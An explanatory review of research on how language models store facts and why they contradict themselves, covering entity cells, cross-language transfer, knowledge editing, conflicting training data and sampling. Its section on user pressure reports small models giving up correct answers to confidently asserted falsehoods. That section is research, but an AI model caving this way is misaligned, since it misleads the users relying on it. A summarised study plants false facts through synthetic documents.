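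They also replaced names with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and activated the cell for the missing entity. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, this put a correct answer back in its top five predictions 63.3% of the time. Activating a different entity's cell did so only 1.8% of the time. The researchers found the same cell for most of the spellings of Obama's name they tried, and they report similar results for acronyms and names in other languages.

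If OLMo or Gemma has an entity cell for France, Elhelo and colleagues' search would have rejected it, because removing it would damage answers about France in every format. Entity cells therefore make it more plausible that different kinds of question share access to a fact. But Yona and colleagues tested recall only with open questions, and the causal evidence was weaker in the other models they examined. Different kinds of question could also activate the same cell and then draw on separate copies of the fact.

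A better test would be to find components the model needs in every format, then change their activity so that the answer becomes Rome instead of Paris. If the answer changed in every format while answers about France's language and currency stayed the same, the formats would have to share something specific to the capital. If nobody could find such components, separate copies would be more likely. Elhelo and colleagues suggest repeating their search within one format while excluding the components already found, which would show how many different sets of components can support the same answer.

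### Asking in another language

Translating a question changes nearly all of its words but not the fact it asks about. For *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) wrote 384 questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages. One article, found only in German, is about Tobias Meister, a German actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt. A model probably learned about him mostly from German text.

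When GPT-4o answered a question correctly in the original language, it also answered correctly in the other languages 67% of the time. For Gemini 2.0 Pro, the rate was 65%. Rates were much higher between languages that share a script. Gemini's was 100% from German to Indonesian, which both use the Latin alphabet, but 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese. Naming the original language in the prompt raised the rate for the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash from 62.3% to 70%, so the model had stored at least some of the facts it failed to recall.

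These models are now old, but Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, found that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 still had gaps on these questions. They suggest that a model's top answer is often the same in both languages but less probable in one, as if the sampling temperature had been raised. If the fact were accessible in only one language, the model's top answer in the other should instead be unrelated.

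To separate these explanations, Piratla and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question in each language and combined each set of ten. Combining answers reduces random variation, so it should make the results agree across languages only if the most likely answer is the same in each. The gap between languages shrank steadily as they added samples. With all ten, the combined answers were indistinguishable across languages for about 90% of the questions from *ECLeKTic*, by a measure of text similarity.

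That 90% is a share of all the questions, not just those with errors, so it may overstate how many errors come from uncertainty. A weak second copy of the fact would also produce scattered answers centred on the right one. Setting the temperature to zero didn't always produce the central answer. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when Kreeda Bharti was founded, its answers at the default temperature averaged 1991.7, close to the correct 1992, but at zero it always answered 1986.

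It is also hard to know whether a model has seen a fact in only one language, since a missing Wikipedia article doesn't rule out other sources. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) controlled this directly in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*. They took a model trained on English and continued training it on Persian text, after deleting every sentence that mentioned the subjects of 500 test facts. They then tested the model by comparing the probabilities it gave to sentences containing each of five possible answers.

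Of the facts this model got right in English, it got 39.9% right in Persian. The original English model, which had no Persian training, got 27.5%, and a model trained on the complete Persian text got 59.7%. Deleting a similar amount of unrelated text barely changed Persian accuracy, so the loss came from the missing facts. Some knowledge evidently transfers between languages, but most of it didn't in this model. There was almost no transfer for subjects that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the English data, while transfer reached 46% to 51% for subjects that appeared between 100,000 and 10 million times. The model had only 572 million weights, and English and Persian use different scripts, so transfer may be better in larger models and between closer languages.

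A network can develop either shared or separate storage for the same fact, depending on its training data. Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, trained networks of about 2 million weights on invented biographies in two artificial languages. The networks recalled more than 99% of facts in the language they had learned them in, but between 40% and 100% in the other. Recall in the other language was good only when the network had developed similar internal representations of the same fact in both languages early in training.

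The networks tended to separate the languages when the language was easy to identify and helped predict the answer. For example, Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often, so a network can reduce its loss by learning which cities go with which language before it learns individual facts. Balancing the answers across the two languages improved transfer, even when the number of facts that appeared in both stayed the same. One network transferred years perfectly but not cities, so a single model can share some kinds of fact between languages but not others.

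The same explanation might apply to question formats, which are easy to tell apart and may also appear with different facts in the training data. Blum and colleagues didn't test this.

### Changing a fact and its consequences

Another way to test whether a fact is stored only once is to edit it in the model's weights and check whether the answers that depend on it change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) did this in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, using a benchmark called RippleEdits. One of their edits gives the musician Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then name Prince as Carminowe's sibling. Because Prince founded Paisley Park Records, it should also include Carminowe when asked for the siblings of the label's founder. Its answer about who Prince's mother is should stay the same.

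The researchers counted only successful edits and used only test questions for which the model had already passed a check. Even so, editing methods that change the weights, including ROME, averaged only 38% to 66% across several models. But edits did carry over to other names for the same subject, such as Prince Roger Nelson, at least 86.8% of the time.

Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better. With LLaMA, a model with 7 billion weights, this method scored 29 percentage points higher than ROME on average. LLaMA could therefore infer many of the fact's consequences when the fact was in the prompt.

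These failures aren't direct evidence that the edited fact has a second copy. Prince's siblings and Carminowe's siblings are different facts, which even a database could store in separate records. Cohen and colleagues also examined 200 of LLaMA's failures after ROME edits, and the model gave the original answer in 20.5% of them. In 45% it wrote something like "unknown", and in the rest it gave a different wrong answer or unrelated text. If an untouched copy of the old fact usually caused these failures, we would expect the model to give the old answer more often.

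Newer editing methods still have this problem. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for two of them, SUIT and AlphaEdit, on 100 edits to well-known subjects. Both scored 100% on questions that used another name for the subject, but on logical consequences, such as reversing a sibling relation, SUIT scored 26% and AlphaEdit 21%. Both scored zero on questions that reach the subject through another fact, like the one about Paisley Park Records. One possible reason is that these edits act where the network processes the subject's name. When the question doesn't contain the name, the network may identify the subject only in layers after the edited ones.

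Editing one fact can also change others that it shouldn't. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) compared the gradients of different facts, meaning the weight changes that would make each fact more likely. An edit tended to affect facts with similar gradients, whether or not they followed logically from the edited fact. After an edit that made Leonardo a citizen of Syria, models including GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 also completed "Leonardo is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The original and negated sentences share most of their words, so they probably use many of the same weights.

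How well a new fact spreads also depends on how the model learns it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They compared AlphaEdit with further training on 40,000 varied documents consistent with the false fact, including invented news articles and textbooks. They then gave the model tasks that involved the fact only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

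AlphaEdit rarely changed the model's behaviour on these tasks, but training on documents often did. An important reason was that the documents were varied, much as varied wording helped the models that learned about Zorvathine. So when a direct edit fails to carry over, the cause may be the edit itself rather than how the model stores facts it learned in ordinary training.

Even training on documents didn't always make the model's answers consistent. After training on texts in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems. But when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it could identify the law as false. The model had presumably retained the true inverse square law from its original training, and the kind of question affected which law it used.

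## How conflicting training texts lead to conflicting answers

Slocum and colleagues deliberately trained a model on a law of gravity that contradicted what it had already learned. Ordinary training data contain many unplanned contradictions. *Conflicts in Texts*, a survey by Liu and Roth (2025), cites a finding that 25% of unambiguous factual questions typed into Google bring up pages with conflicting evidence. Developers train language models on web pages like these, and next-token prediction has no step for deciding which page is right.

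### Why training doesn't settle disputes

A survey in 2016 found that Mount Bartle Frere, the highest mountain in Queensland, is 1,611 metres high. Some websites still give an older figure of 1,622. Suppose that 70% of the training texts that mention the height give the new figure and 30% give the old one. If *q* is the probability that a model gives to 1,611, and the rest goes to 1,622, its average loss on these texts is

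$$L(q) = -0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

The slope of this curve, $-0.7/q + 0.3/(1-q)$, is zero at *q* = 0.7, where the loss is 0.61. A model that gave 99% probability to the correct figure would have a loss of 1.39, because its loss on each text with the old figure would be 4.6. The loss is always lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the texts. If most of the texts had the old figure, the loss would be lowest when the model gave the old figure the higher probability.

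A model can lower its loss further by learning which texts tend to give which answer. Take the question of whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Suppose that the correct answer, "no", appears 90% of the time in reference works and 20% of the time in popular lore, and that the training data contain equal amounts of both. A model that ignores the difference does best by giving "no" a probability of 55% everywhere, for an average loss of 0.69. A model that recognises the kind of text and uses 90% in one and 20% in the other has an average loss of 0.41. So training pushes a model towards repeating the misconception in the kinds of text where people repeat it.

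### A sum over kinds of source

A user's prompt usually leaves some doubt about what kind of text it belongs to. The best prediction is then an average over the possibilities:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_s P(s \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, s)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *a* an answer and *s* a kind of source. The term $P(s \mid x)$ is the share of each kind of source in the mixture, which depends on how strongly the prompt suggests it. Two prompts about the Great Wall might work out like this:

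| Prompt | Share of reference works | Share of popular lore | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worded like an encyclopedia | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 |
| Worded like pub trivia | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34 |

Greedy decoding gives "no" to the first prompt and "yes" to the second, though the network's weights are the same for both. The answer changes from "no" to "yes" when the share of reference works falls below about 43%.

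The answer can flip only because the two kinds of source favour different answers. If popular lore gave A 60% of the time, every mixture would give A between 60% and 90% of the time, and the greedy answer would always be "no". Disagreement among texts of the same kind therefore makes a model less certain, but its answer can depend on the wording of the question when different kinds of text favour different answers.

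*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) similarly describes internet text as the work of many agents, each with its own beliefs and style, and proposes that the more truthful agents share recognisable features. The formula describes an ideal predictor of such text. A real network may only approximate it, and needn't calculate the separate terms.

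### Do models match the proportions?

In the most direct test, Krestnikov (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on maths problems (*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*). Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that only matched frequencies would split its probability evenly between them. After adjusting for differences in length, a model with 86 million weights gave the correct solutions 49.3% of the probability when all the wrong solutions followed one false rule, and 59.0% when the errors were random. Models with up to 3 billion weights showed the same contrast.

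The model also favoured the false answer more often when the false rule was more common. It gave the false answer a higher probability in 72% of comparisons when the false rule accounted for 60% of the solutions, and in 90% of comparisons when it accounted for 80%. In another test, Krestnikov changed names in half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, replacing every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo", for example. Models trained on the mixture favoured the original version slightly less than half the time.

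Consistent errors probably survive better because a model can learn a rule from one problem and use it on the next, but can't predict a random mistake. The exact reason is still unclear. Krestnikov proposed that models favor correct solutions because they are easier to compress, then withdrew that explanation when two experiments designed to support it turned out to measure something else. Correct answers also did beat one consistent false rule, with 55.6%. The study is a single-author preprint about small models, so it is better evidence about the training objective than about current assistants.

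A model already trained on a lot of text is influenced more by some new texts than by others. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and trained the 7-billion-weight LLaMA-2 on conflicting biographies of them. For each person, five newspaper-style biographies gave one set of facts and five novel-style biographies gave another. The trained model gave the newspaper version a higher probability in 63.9% of test statements.

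The mixture formula predicts that a model will favour the facts from the novels when the test statements are written in the style of a novel. When Li and colleagues tested this, the model still favoured the newspaper version 64.8% of the time. This result counts against a simple version of the formula, although the test statements were short, so their style may have revealed little about their source.

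In a further experiment, Li and colleagues attached the names of invented newspapers to the biographies. For some people, nine additional biographies in a neutral style agreed with newspaper A for every one that agreed with newspaper B. Other people had only one biography from each newspaper, and the model tended to favour A's version of those too. The researchers conclude that models learn which sources agree with the majority and give those sources' other claims more probability. This may be the same matching of proportions at a more general level, because the test statements were also neutral in style and neutral texts had agreed with A nine times out of ten. When they made novels the more consistent source, the preference for newspapers reversed.

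Developers can make a text's source easier to recognise by labelling it. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web address in front of it for the first 90% of training. They gave a model with 1.6 billion weights questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. It got 54.7% right with no address in the prompt, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, factmonster.com, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content. With 1,000 questions, the small drop for 4chan could be chance, but the larger gain for the trivia site is less likely to be.

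Adding suitable web addresses to the prompt of a model trained without them raised its average score on ten tests by only 0.1 points. However, Wikipedia's address made that model's writing less toxic, so it had learned something about the style that goes with the address. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) cites a finding that source labels in training help only when the prompt is long enough to reveal the type of text. That fits the mixture formula, since a short prompt is weak evidence about its source. None of these tests used questions on which the sources were known to disagree. They therefore show that a prompt can make answers better or worse, but give only indirect evidence that it can affect which of several conflicting answers the model gives.

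### Outdated facts and popular misconceptions

Texts often conflict because some are out of date. Liu and Roth give the example of Amazon Web Services, which Matt Garman has led since June 2024. A model may still name Andy Jassy, an earlier chief executive. The pages that name Jassy were right when written, and many are still online.

A model's *knowledge cut-off* is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Most of the data were written well before that date, so when a fact has changed, the old answer can appear more often than the new one even if the data include the change. In the mixture formula, the kinds of source would be periods of time. A prompt that mentions recent events should raise the share of recent texts, while a question with no date could get either the old or the new answer. One remedy Liu and Roth describe is to train models with timestamps, so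 that a prompt can specify the date.

In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of such conflicts in three models with about 7 billion weights each. They compared static facts with facts that editors had changed repeatedly on Wikidata, and with claims that Wikipedia editors had disputed. They expected the models' answers to vary more for changing and disputed facts. This happened in some cases, but Llama-2's answers varied slightly less for changing facts than for static ones, and Qwen2's varied about equally for disputed and static facts.

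The difference was clearer when the researchers put a passage with a different answer in the prompt. Llama-2 adopted the passage's answer for 78% of static facts, 61% of changing facts and 64% of disputed ones. Marjanović and colleagues attribute the lower rates for changing and disputed facts to competing answers in the model's memory. But without a passage, none of the models got more than about 13% of the static or changing facts right, so many of their varied answers probably came from a lack of knowledge rather than conflicting knowledge. The number of edits is also only a rough guide to how much the training texts disagreed.

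Popular misconceptions are another source of conflict. They resemble Krestnikov's consistent false rule because many people make the same mistake. TruthfulQA, a benchmark from 2021, contains questions that people often answer wrongly because of such misconceptions. Joshi and colleagues tested Alpaca, an early assistant, on 164 of these questions, and an automatic judge rated 39% of its answers truthful. Further training on truthful answers to other TruthfulQA questions raised that share to 74%, while training on untruthful answers instead lowered it to 10%. The researchers' own ratings were lower but also rose after the truthful training, from 32% to 58%.

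The training and test questions concerned unrelated facts, so the model hadn't just memorized the test answers. It seems to have already stored many of the correct answers, and the training made it more likely to give them. Training on ordinary trivia questions didn't help. However, Joshi and colleagues point out that "no" is the right answer to many TruthfulQA questions, a pattern a model could learn. On a different set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

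Today's assistants have had far more post-training than Alpaca, which should help them avoid well-known misconceptions. But a high score on TruthfulQA would be weak evidence that they do. Its questions and answers have been public for five years, so a current model may have trained on them and could still repeat misconceptions that nobody has listed.

### Where the two answers meet

Researchers can also look for intra-memory conflict inside the network. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) wrote biographies of 2,000 invented people. For half of these people, they added a second biography that changed one fact, such as the person's university. They trained four models with 1 to 4 billion weights on all the biographies, and a "clean" copy of each on data without the contradictions.

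They then converted the internal vectors at each layer into rankings of the next token, as Geva and colleagues had done. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both copies' predictions became steadily more certain until about layer 40. After that, the clean copy's predictions became even more certain, while the conflicted copy's became less certain as probability moved to competing answers. The other three models showed a similar pattern in their last few layers.

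Pham and colleagues infer that the model's answer forms early and that the conflicting fact appears only near the final layer. But the method they used is unreliable in early layers, so it could have missed earlier signs of the second answer.

To find out which components affected the outcome, the researchers copied activity from the clean model into the conflicted one. Replacing the output of a single late attention layer switched the answer in 21% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. Amplifying up to 30 attention heads that favoured the other answer switched it in 84% to 99% of cases. The heads that mattered varied from fact to fact. Intervening only on heads that were important in at least half of the cases was much less successful, so the researchers found no evidence of a general mechanism for resolving conflicts.

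They propose that separate circuits retrieve the two universities, and the model gives whichever answer the prompt activates more strongly. This resembles the adding up of scores that Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia. The two biographies of each person didn't differ systematically in style, so a prompt may favour one answer without identifying a kind of source. Matching one stored association better than the other could be enough.

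The interventions worked less well on facts from *DYNAMICQA*. Amplifying heads switched the answer in 48% to 78% of cases, and replacing one layer did so in 14% to 43%. Even these conflicts were artificial, because the researchers trained the models on altered versions of the texts. They also intervened only on attention heads, not on the MLP layers, which may store many of the facts. The study locates conflicts created by deliberate training, but those in a model trained on the web may look different.

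### Tracing an answer to its training texts

People often explain contradictory answers by claiming that different prompts draw on different "parts of the training data". Taken literally, this is wrong, because the network has no documents to consult when it answers. It could still be true in a looser sense if some documents did more than others to make an answer likely. *Influence functions* are a way to estimate this. They ask how the probability of an answer would change if training had counted one document slightly more:

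$$I(z, a) = \nabla_\theta \log P(a \mid x)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \log P(z)$$

On the right, $\nabla_\theta \log P(z)$ is the change to the weights θ that would make document *z* more likely, and $\nabla_\theta \log P(a \mid x)$ is the change that would make the answer more likely. If these changes point in similar directions, counting the document more would usually raise the probability of the answer. The matrix *H* describes how sharply the total loss rises when the weights move in each direction. Its inverse reduces the effect of changes that would make the model's predictions for other texts much worse.

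*H* depends on the whole training set, so the influence of a single document depends on all the others. For a large model, *H* is far too big to calculate exactly, so researchers approximate it. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues approximated it for models with up to 52 billion weights. They found that a document's influence fell to nearly zero when they reversed the order of its key phrases, which fits the reversal curse.

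The influence scores of individual documents also don't add up to their combined influence. Suppose seven texts give the height of Mount Bartle Frere as 1,611 metres, three give 1,622, and a model gives the two answers in exactly those proportions. Removing one of the seven lowers the probability of 1,611 from 70% to 66.7%, or 3.3 points. Seven times that is about 23 points, but removing all seven texts would lower the probability by the full 70. When a fact appears in thousands of documents, each may have almost no influence, even though together they are the reason for the answer.

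OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, takes a simpler approach. It searches the training data of the institute's OLMo models for long passages that match the model's answer word for word, and shows the documents they come from. It can do this because the institute publishes the data. A search for both heights of the mountain would show whether the training texts disagreed. A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the matching document caused the answer. The model might have learned the fact from texts with other wordings or in another language, which OLMoTrace would miss.

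A prompt can favour associations that the model learned mostly from certain kinds of text. But no one can sort the weights by document, because all the documents change the same weights, and the effect of each one depends on what the network has already learned.

### Choosing a speaker

A prompt can also suggest who is speaking. In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds argued that it helps to think of a chatbot as playing a character. The opening of a conversation is compatible with many possible characters, and each new sentence rules some of them out. For example, a chatbot playing a guessing game may claim to have thought of an object without having settled on one. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then reruns that last step, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. (A model with a hidden chain of thought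 could write down an object first and stick to it.)

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes a later version of this account, the *Persona Selection Model*. In this version, a model constantly identifies the persona that best fits the context, because it learned in pretraining to predict text by taking on the role of its writer.

This is the mixture formula with speakers in place of sources. Because a speaker has many beliefs, this version also predicts that a prompt that changes the speaker will change many answers together. Joshi and colleagues tested this idea by training small transformers on equations from invented agents. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, so an agent might mean addition by a symbol that another used for subtraction. When some agents were truthful about nearly every operator and others about almost none, the models could predict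 that an agent who had been truthful about some operators would be truthful about others. They couldn't do this reliably when each agent was truthful about a different set of operators.

Post-training should make the speaker less dependent on the prompt. Joshi and colleagues suggest, based on their Alpaca results, that training on truthful answers led the model to answer as a truthful speaker even when a question suggested an untruthful one. Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default when the prompt is formatted as a conversation, which is another sign that post-training can tie behaviour to the assistant rather than to the wording of a question.

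Suppose that, in the Great Wall example, post-training gives an assistant speaker a fixed 70% share of the mixture, and this speaker gives answer A 90% of the time. The other 30% still depends on the prompt. The encyclopedic prompt now gives A a probability of 0.86, and the trivia prompt 0.73. The wording still changes the probability, but the right answer is the most likely one for both prompts.

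Real post-training may not work so uniformly. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) compares 31 models and reports that post-training's effect on the balance between memorised facts and facts in the prompt varied across model families. The phrasing of a question could also substantially change how much a model relied on memorised facts.

Keeping a model's character consistent also can't resolve conflicts between reputable sources. Some government websites still give Mount Bartle Frere's old height, so a careful, truthful assistant could have learned either figure from a respectable source, and its answer may still depend on how someone asks.

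## Contradictory answers: their kinds, how often they occur and what they show about belief

A model that gives the height of Mount Bartle Frere as 1,611 metres in one conversation and 1,622 in another has contradicted itself. Conflicting training texts may be the reason, but a random draw could have the same result, and so could a user who insists on the wrong figure. It helps to sort contradictions by what changed between the two answers:

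| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Nothing (repeated samples) | Two people type the same question and get different heights |
| The wording | "How high is it?" gets 1,611 and "What is its elevation?" gets 1,622 |
| A negation | The model agrees that the mountain is 1,611 metres high, and also that it isn't |
| The task, from answering to checking | The model answers 1,622, then marks that answer as wrong |
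| Pressure from the user | The model answers 1,611, then switches to 1,622 when the user objects |
| Material in the prompt | The model answers 1,611, but gives 1,622 after reading an old web page |

A consistent model would give the same height however the question is worded, because rewording adds no information about the mountain. Changing the answer can be reasonable when the prompt includes an objection or an old web page, because these add a competing claim.

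### Disagreement from sampling alone

Suppose a model gives 1,611 a probability of 0.7 and 1,622 a probability of 0.3. Two people who ask the same question get different answers if the first gets 1,611 and the second 1,622, or the other way round:

$$0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$$

The chance that two samples disagree is $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is the probability of each possible answer. A model that gives two answers with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 therefore contradicts itself in 42% of pairs of samples, although its weights and the prompt stay the same. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would change the probabilities to about 0.84 and 0.16, and reduce the rate to 26%. Greedy decoding should reduce it to zero.

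*Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) cites studies in which repeating a request produced different outputs, even under greedy decoding or on hosted services that should have been deterministic. One cause is that a server may add the same numbers in a different order when it is also handling other requests. Rounding can then make the totals differ slightly, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks.

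Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models each question from a multiple-choice test of general knowledge ten times. They counted a model as consistent on a question if it chose the same option at least nine times. A model that chose between two options with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 would meet this standard only about 15% of the time. At low temperatures, models with 2 to 8 billion weights were typically consistent on 50% to 80% of the questions. Three models with roughly 50 to 80 billion weights were consistent on 87% to 99%, including in runs at a temperature of 1.

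Stronger models can still disagree with themselves on harder tasks. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents analysed the same data several times and had to decide whether financial returns were predictable. Two runs of the same agent reached opposite conclusions 12% of the time with Opus, 15% with Sol and 20% with Terra. For the smaller Qwen3-32B, the reported agreement implies a rate of about 47%, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses. Such an analysis involves many random choices, so these rates don't carry over to simple factual questions.

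### Rewording the question

Elazar and colleagues showed in 2021 that paraphrasing a prompt affects which facts a model expresses, though the models they tested are tiny by current standards. In *Measuring LLM Self-consistency* (2024), Jacomy and Borra asked several models from 2023 for the birth dates of 128 people. They worded each request in 32 nearly identical ways, for example by swapping "date" for "day", and set the temperature at or near zero to limit random variation. GPT-4 was the most consistent model. When two of its 32 answers about the same person were picked at random, they agreed 70.5% of the time on average. Across all the models, answers about famous people were more consistent.

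GPT-5 can also go from a right answer to a wrong one when a question is reworded. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained two small models to reword questions in ways that cause errors, while another model checked that each new version kept the meaning. Across three sets of questions, 4.5% to 9.9% of those GPT-5 had first answered correctly got a wrong answer after one rewording, and 12% to 26% got at least one wrong answer after five. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, the figure after one rewording was 23% to 55%.

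If every question in that set had the same 9.9% chance of failing each time, 41% would have failed at least once in five attempts. Only 26% did, so some questions must have been much more likely to fail than others. That fits the idea that rewording matters most when a model's leading candidate answers are close.

Ordinary rewording would presumably cause fewer errors, because Yu and colleagues rewarded their paraphrasers for causing them. The study also started only from correct answers. Some of those might have changed to wrong ones if the same question had been repeated, and the study didn't count wrong answers that rewording corrected.

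Such gains can hide the losses in an average score. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly and a 30% chance of giving one particular wrong answer. It gets about 70 right. If the questions are reworded and asked again, and the rewording doesn't change these probabilities, about 21 of the 70 right answers turn wrong and about 21 of the 30 wrong answers turn right. The score is still about 70, but about 42 answers have changed.

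So GPT-5's answers can be fragile even though Calderon and colleagues found that phrasing had no significant effect on average. Pinhanez and colleagues found the same pattern without rewording the questions. At a temperature of 0.7, the base version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights answered only 25% of the questions consistently. But its accuracy over the whole test was stable at 52%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point across the ten runs.

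Some studies do find that rewording questions changes the average score. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, report that paraphrasing raised GPT-4o's score by 8.9 points and lowered Llama 3.3's by 13.6. They used only 100 questions, so chance could account for much of the difference. To measure the effect of wording, a study would have to count how many answers change from right to wrong and from wrong to right, then compare those counts with the changes from repeating the original question.

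### Negations and second looks

Exactly one of a claim and its negation must be true. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) calls this requirement *negation consistency*. It gives the example of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, which answered "true" when asked whether an albatross is an organism and also when asked whether an albatross is not an organism.

More recent models also have trouble with negation. A model that names Paris as the capital of France should give a different answer when asked for a city that is not the capital. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tested this with questions about facts, logic and images. Negating the question changed the answer in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases where the model had originally been right, depending on the model. When the answer did change, the new one was usually of the right type, such as another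 city.

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) used 350 families of logic problems, each with several equivalent versions. GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86.6% of the families and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini on 60.3%. Prompting the models to reason step by step made no significant difference. GPT-5.4 was consistent on every family that required combining several facts or tested rules such as "not (A or B)" meaning "not A and not B". It was consistent on only 50% of the families with nested negations, where one "not" sits inside another. The problems came from templates, so the rates may differ for natural language.

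These results suggest that models often process the word "not" incorrectly. A model that overlooks it in effect answers the same question twice, which is a different failure from holding two opposite views about albatrosses.

A model can also reject its own answer when someone asks it to check, much as Llama could reject the false law of gravity it had used to solve problems. Asking a model for an answer and asking it to judge one are different question formats, which may rely on partly different weights.

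In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked four models with 7 to 14 billion weights to judge their own answers, and recorded the probability each model gave to "True". They then paired wrong answers with right ones. When a model's errors varied from sample to sample, it gave the wrong answer the lower probability in 67% to 85% of pairs. When it made the same error every time, it did so in only 53% to 75%. The models' judgements therefore separated right answers from wrong ones less well when the error was consistent, though these figures don't measure how many answers a model would reject outright.

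### Pressure from a user

Users can often get a small model to abandon a correct answer. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, started with questions that a model had answered correctly when they were worded in two ways. A simulated user then contradicted the model, confidently asserted a particular false answer, insisted on it, and finally appealed to an authority. Eight small open models adopted the false answer in 52% to 96% of cases. The temperature was zero, so random sampling doesn't explain the changes.

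On the 78 questions that qualified for all three sizes of Qwen 3.5, the model with 9 billion weights gave in 45 percentage points less often than the one with 2 billion. The model with 4 billion weights gave in 27 percentage points more often when the user spread the objections over several turns than when the user made them all at once at the end.

Giving in doesn't change the weights, and in a new conversation the models returned to the right answer in 78.5% to 97.5% of the cases where they had given in. Within the same conversation, the rate varied far more. It was only 8% for Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights, while one version of DeepSeek-R1 returned to the right answer in all 62 cases.

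The new conversations also used a different final question, so Dutta and colleagues ran another test that changed only the history. Llama was right in 16 of 46 cases with the full history, but in 42 of 46 when the history contained just the original question and a neutral reply. So the earlier turns were suppressing a fact that Llama could still recall. The researchers found no statistically reliable difference in the Qwen and DeepSeek models they tested.

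Objections are sometimes correct, so a model should sometimes change its answer. How often it gives in means little unless we also know whether it accepts true corrections and resists false ones. Dutta and colleagues mention two other benchmarks that test both.

### When the prompt supplies another answer

A prompt can also contradict a model's memory without anyone objecting to the model's answer. *Memory vs. Context?* tested 31 models, the largest with 32 billion weights, on prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the capital of Poland. On average, the models gave the remembered capital 30% of the time. The average was 58% for the official languages of countries and 7% for the founders of companies. The figure for founders was low partly because the smaller models had never learned who the founders were.

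Larger models tended to rely more on memory, but the wording of the final question could matter more than any other factor. In Qwen3-14B, replacing an ordinary question with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course" changed the share of answers from memory by up to 95 percentage points. All 31 models were more likely to repeat a false claim when a coherent passage elaborated on it than when it appeared in a single sentence.

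Some researchers had proposed that certain attention heads promote remembered answers and others promote answers from the prompt. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested this by switching off heads one at a time in a version of Gemma with 2 billion weights. Of the four heads with the strongest influence when the prompt contained one false sentence, two had the opposite effect when the prompt contained a whole false passage. A head's effect evidently depends on the input it receives from earlier layers.

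Li and colleagues almost completely restored the answers the model had learned in training by adjusting the output of a few attention heads, even when the prompt included a persuasive passage that contradicted them. So a model that repeats a false claim from its prompt may still have the true one stored in its weights.

A model is often right to follow the prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* gives the example of a model that learned from older texts that Argentina were the football world champions. If the prompt reports that Spain beat Argentina in the 2026 final, the model should name Spain as the champions.

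### Asking again to catch mistakes

Since answers vary, a user can ask several times and take the most common one. This usually finds the answer the model is most likely to give, which may be false. If the model gives the right answer with probability 0.7 and a wrong one with probability 0.3, the majority of 15 samples is right about 95% of the time. If the probabilities are reversed, the majority is wrong just as often.

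Even the most common answer can change between runs when there are many candidate answers. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) compared pairs of GPT-4.1-mini runs, each with 50 answers to the same question. The most common answer differed between the two runs in 40% of pairs for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and in 82% for AIME, a mathematics competition with open-ended answers.

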